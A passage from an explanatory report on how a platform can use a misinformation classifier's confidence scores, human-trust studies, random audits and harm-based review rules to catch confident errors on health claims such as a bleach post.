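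However, people don't always follow a confident machine. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people a supposed lie detector's verdicts on personal stories. People departed further from the more confident verdicts, especially when the verdict was "deceptive". Human involvement either made the results worse or had no effect. This result may not carry over to fact-checking, because calling someone a liar has social consequences that labelling a post about bleach may not have, and these participants had no evidence to consult.

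Showing a classifier's doubt to ordinary readers carries a different risk, because it may make them more likely to believe false claims. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 2,159 Americans saw political headlines with verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5, a much older model. When the model was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9 percentage points. When it wrongly called a true headline false, belief fell by 13 points. Only two false headlines got an unsure verdict, so the 9-point figure is weak evidence. It still suggests that a platform should send posts the classifier is unsure about to reviewers without labeling them "uncertain" for the public.

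People can learn to correct for overconfidence if they find out when the AI was wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people guess from the confidence alone whether an AI's answer was right, and gave them immediate feedback. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten of 50 rounds to 87% in the last ten. When high confidence signalled an error, as it can after a shortcut reverses, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. Reviewers of health claims rarely get such quick feedback, and they get none about posts that never reach them.

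### Audits and rules for confident errors

A system that chooses which posts a person checks by confidence alone will miss the confident errors that critics of selective prediction worry about. The classifier's confidence on the bleach post is 0.99, so almost any threshold lets the post through. An out-of-distribution score may not flag it either, because its words are familiar.

A platform can partly address confident errors by sending reviewers a random sample of the posts that its detector would have left up. Suppose that a million such posts have a confidence of about 0.99 and that 1% of them are false. An audit of 1,000 posts would find about ten of the 10,000 falsehoods. That would remove almost none of them directly, but the platform could estimate that between roughly 0.5% and 1.8% of the posts are false. If reviewers found 50 falsehoods instead, the platform would know that its detector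 was badly overconfident and could change the review threshold so that people check more posts.

Audits catch more when one rumour appears many times. If 1% of the posts repeat the bleach claim, a sample of 1,000 posts is almost certain to include it, and the platform can then search for the other copies. If only one post in 10,000 repeats it, the chance of finding it is about 10%.

A second classifier could detect the errors directly. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) trains one to predict which of a model's answers to biomedical questions are wrong despite a confidence above 0.7. It uses the model's uncertainty and the content of the question and documents. Such a classifier learns from past mistakes, so it may not recognise mistakes on a new topic.

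Rules based on harm don't depend on how the detector classifies a claim. A platform could review every post that recommends swallowing a household chemical, gives a dose or tells patients to stop a treatment. Such a rule would catch the bleach post at any confidence. It would also catch many true posts, including warnings not to drink bleach, and miss dangers that nobody had thought to list. Since highly severe tweets make up less than 1% of Covid-HeRA, the extra work might be manageable if the rules are narrow.

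With both measures in place, a platform can reasonably use confidence to decide the order in which people review lower-risk claims on topics where audits have shown that confidence ranks errors well. On a new topic with no audits yet, the platform could begin by checking 300 random posts that the detector rates reliable with a confidence of about 0.99. If none is false, the error rate for such posts is probably below 1%. If 12 are false, the rate is probably several times higher than the scores imply, and people should review far more posts on that topic, whatever the detector's confidence.
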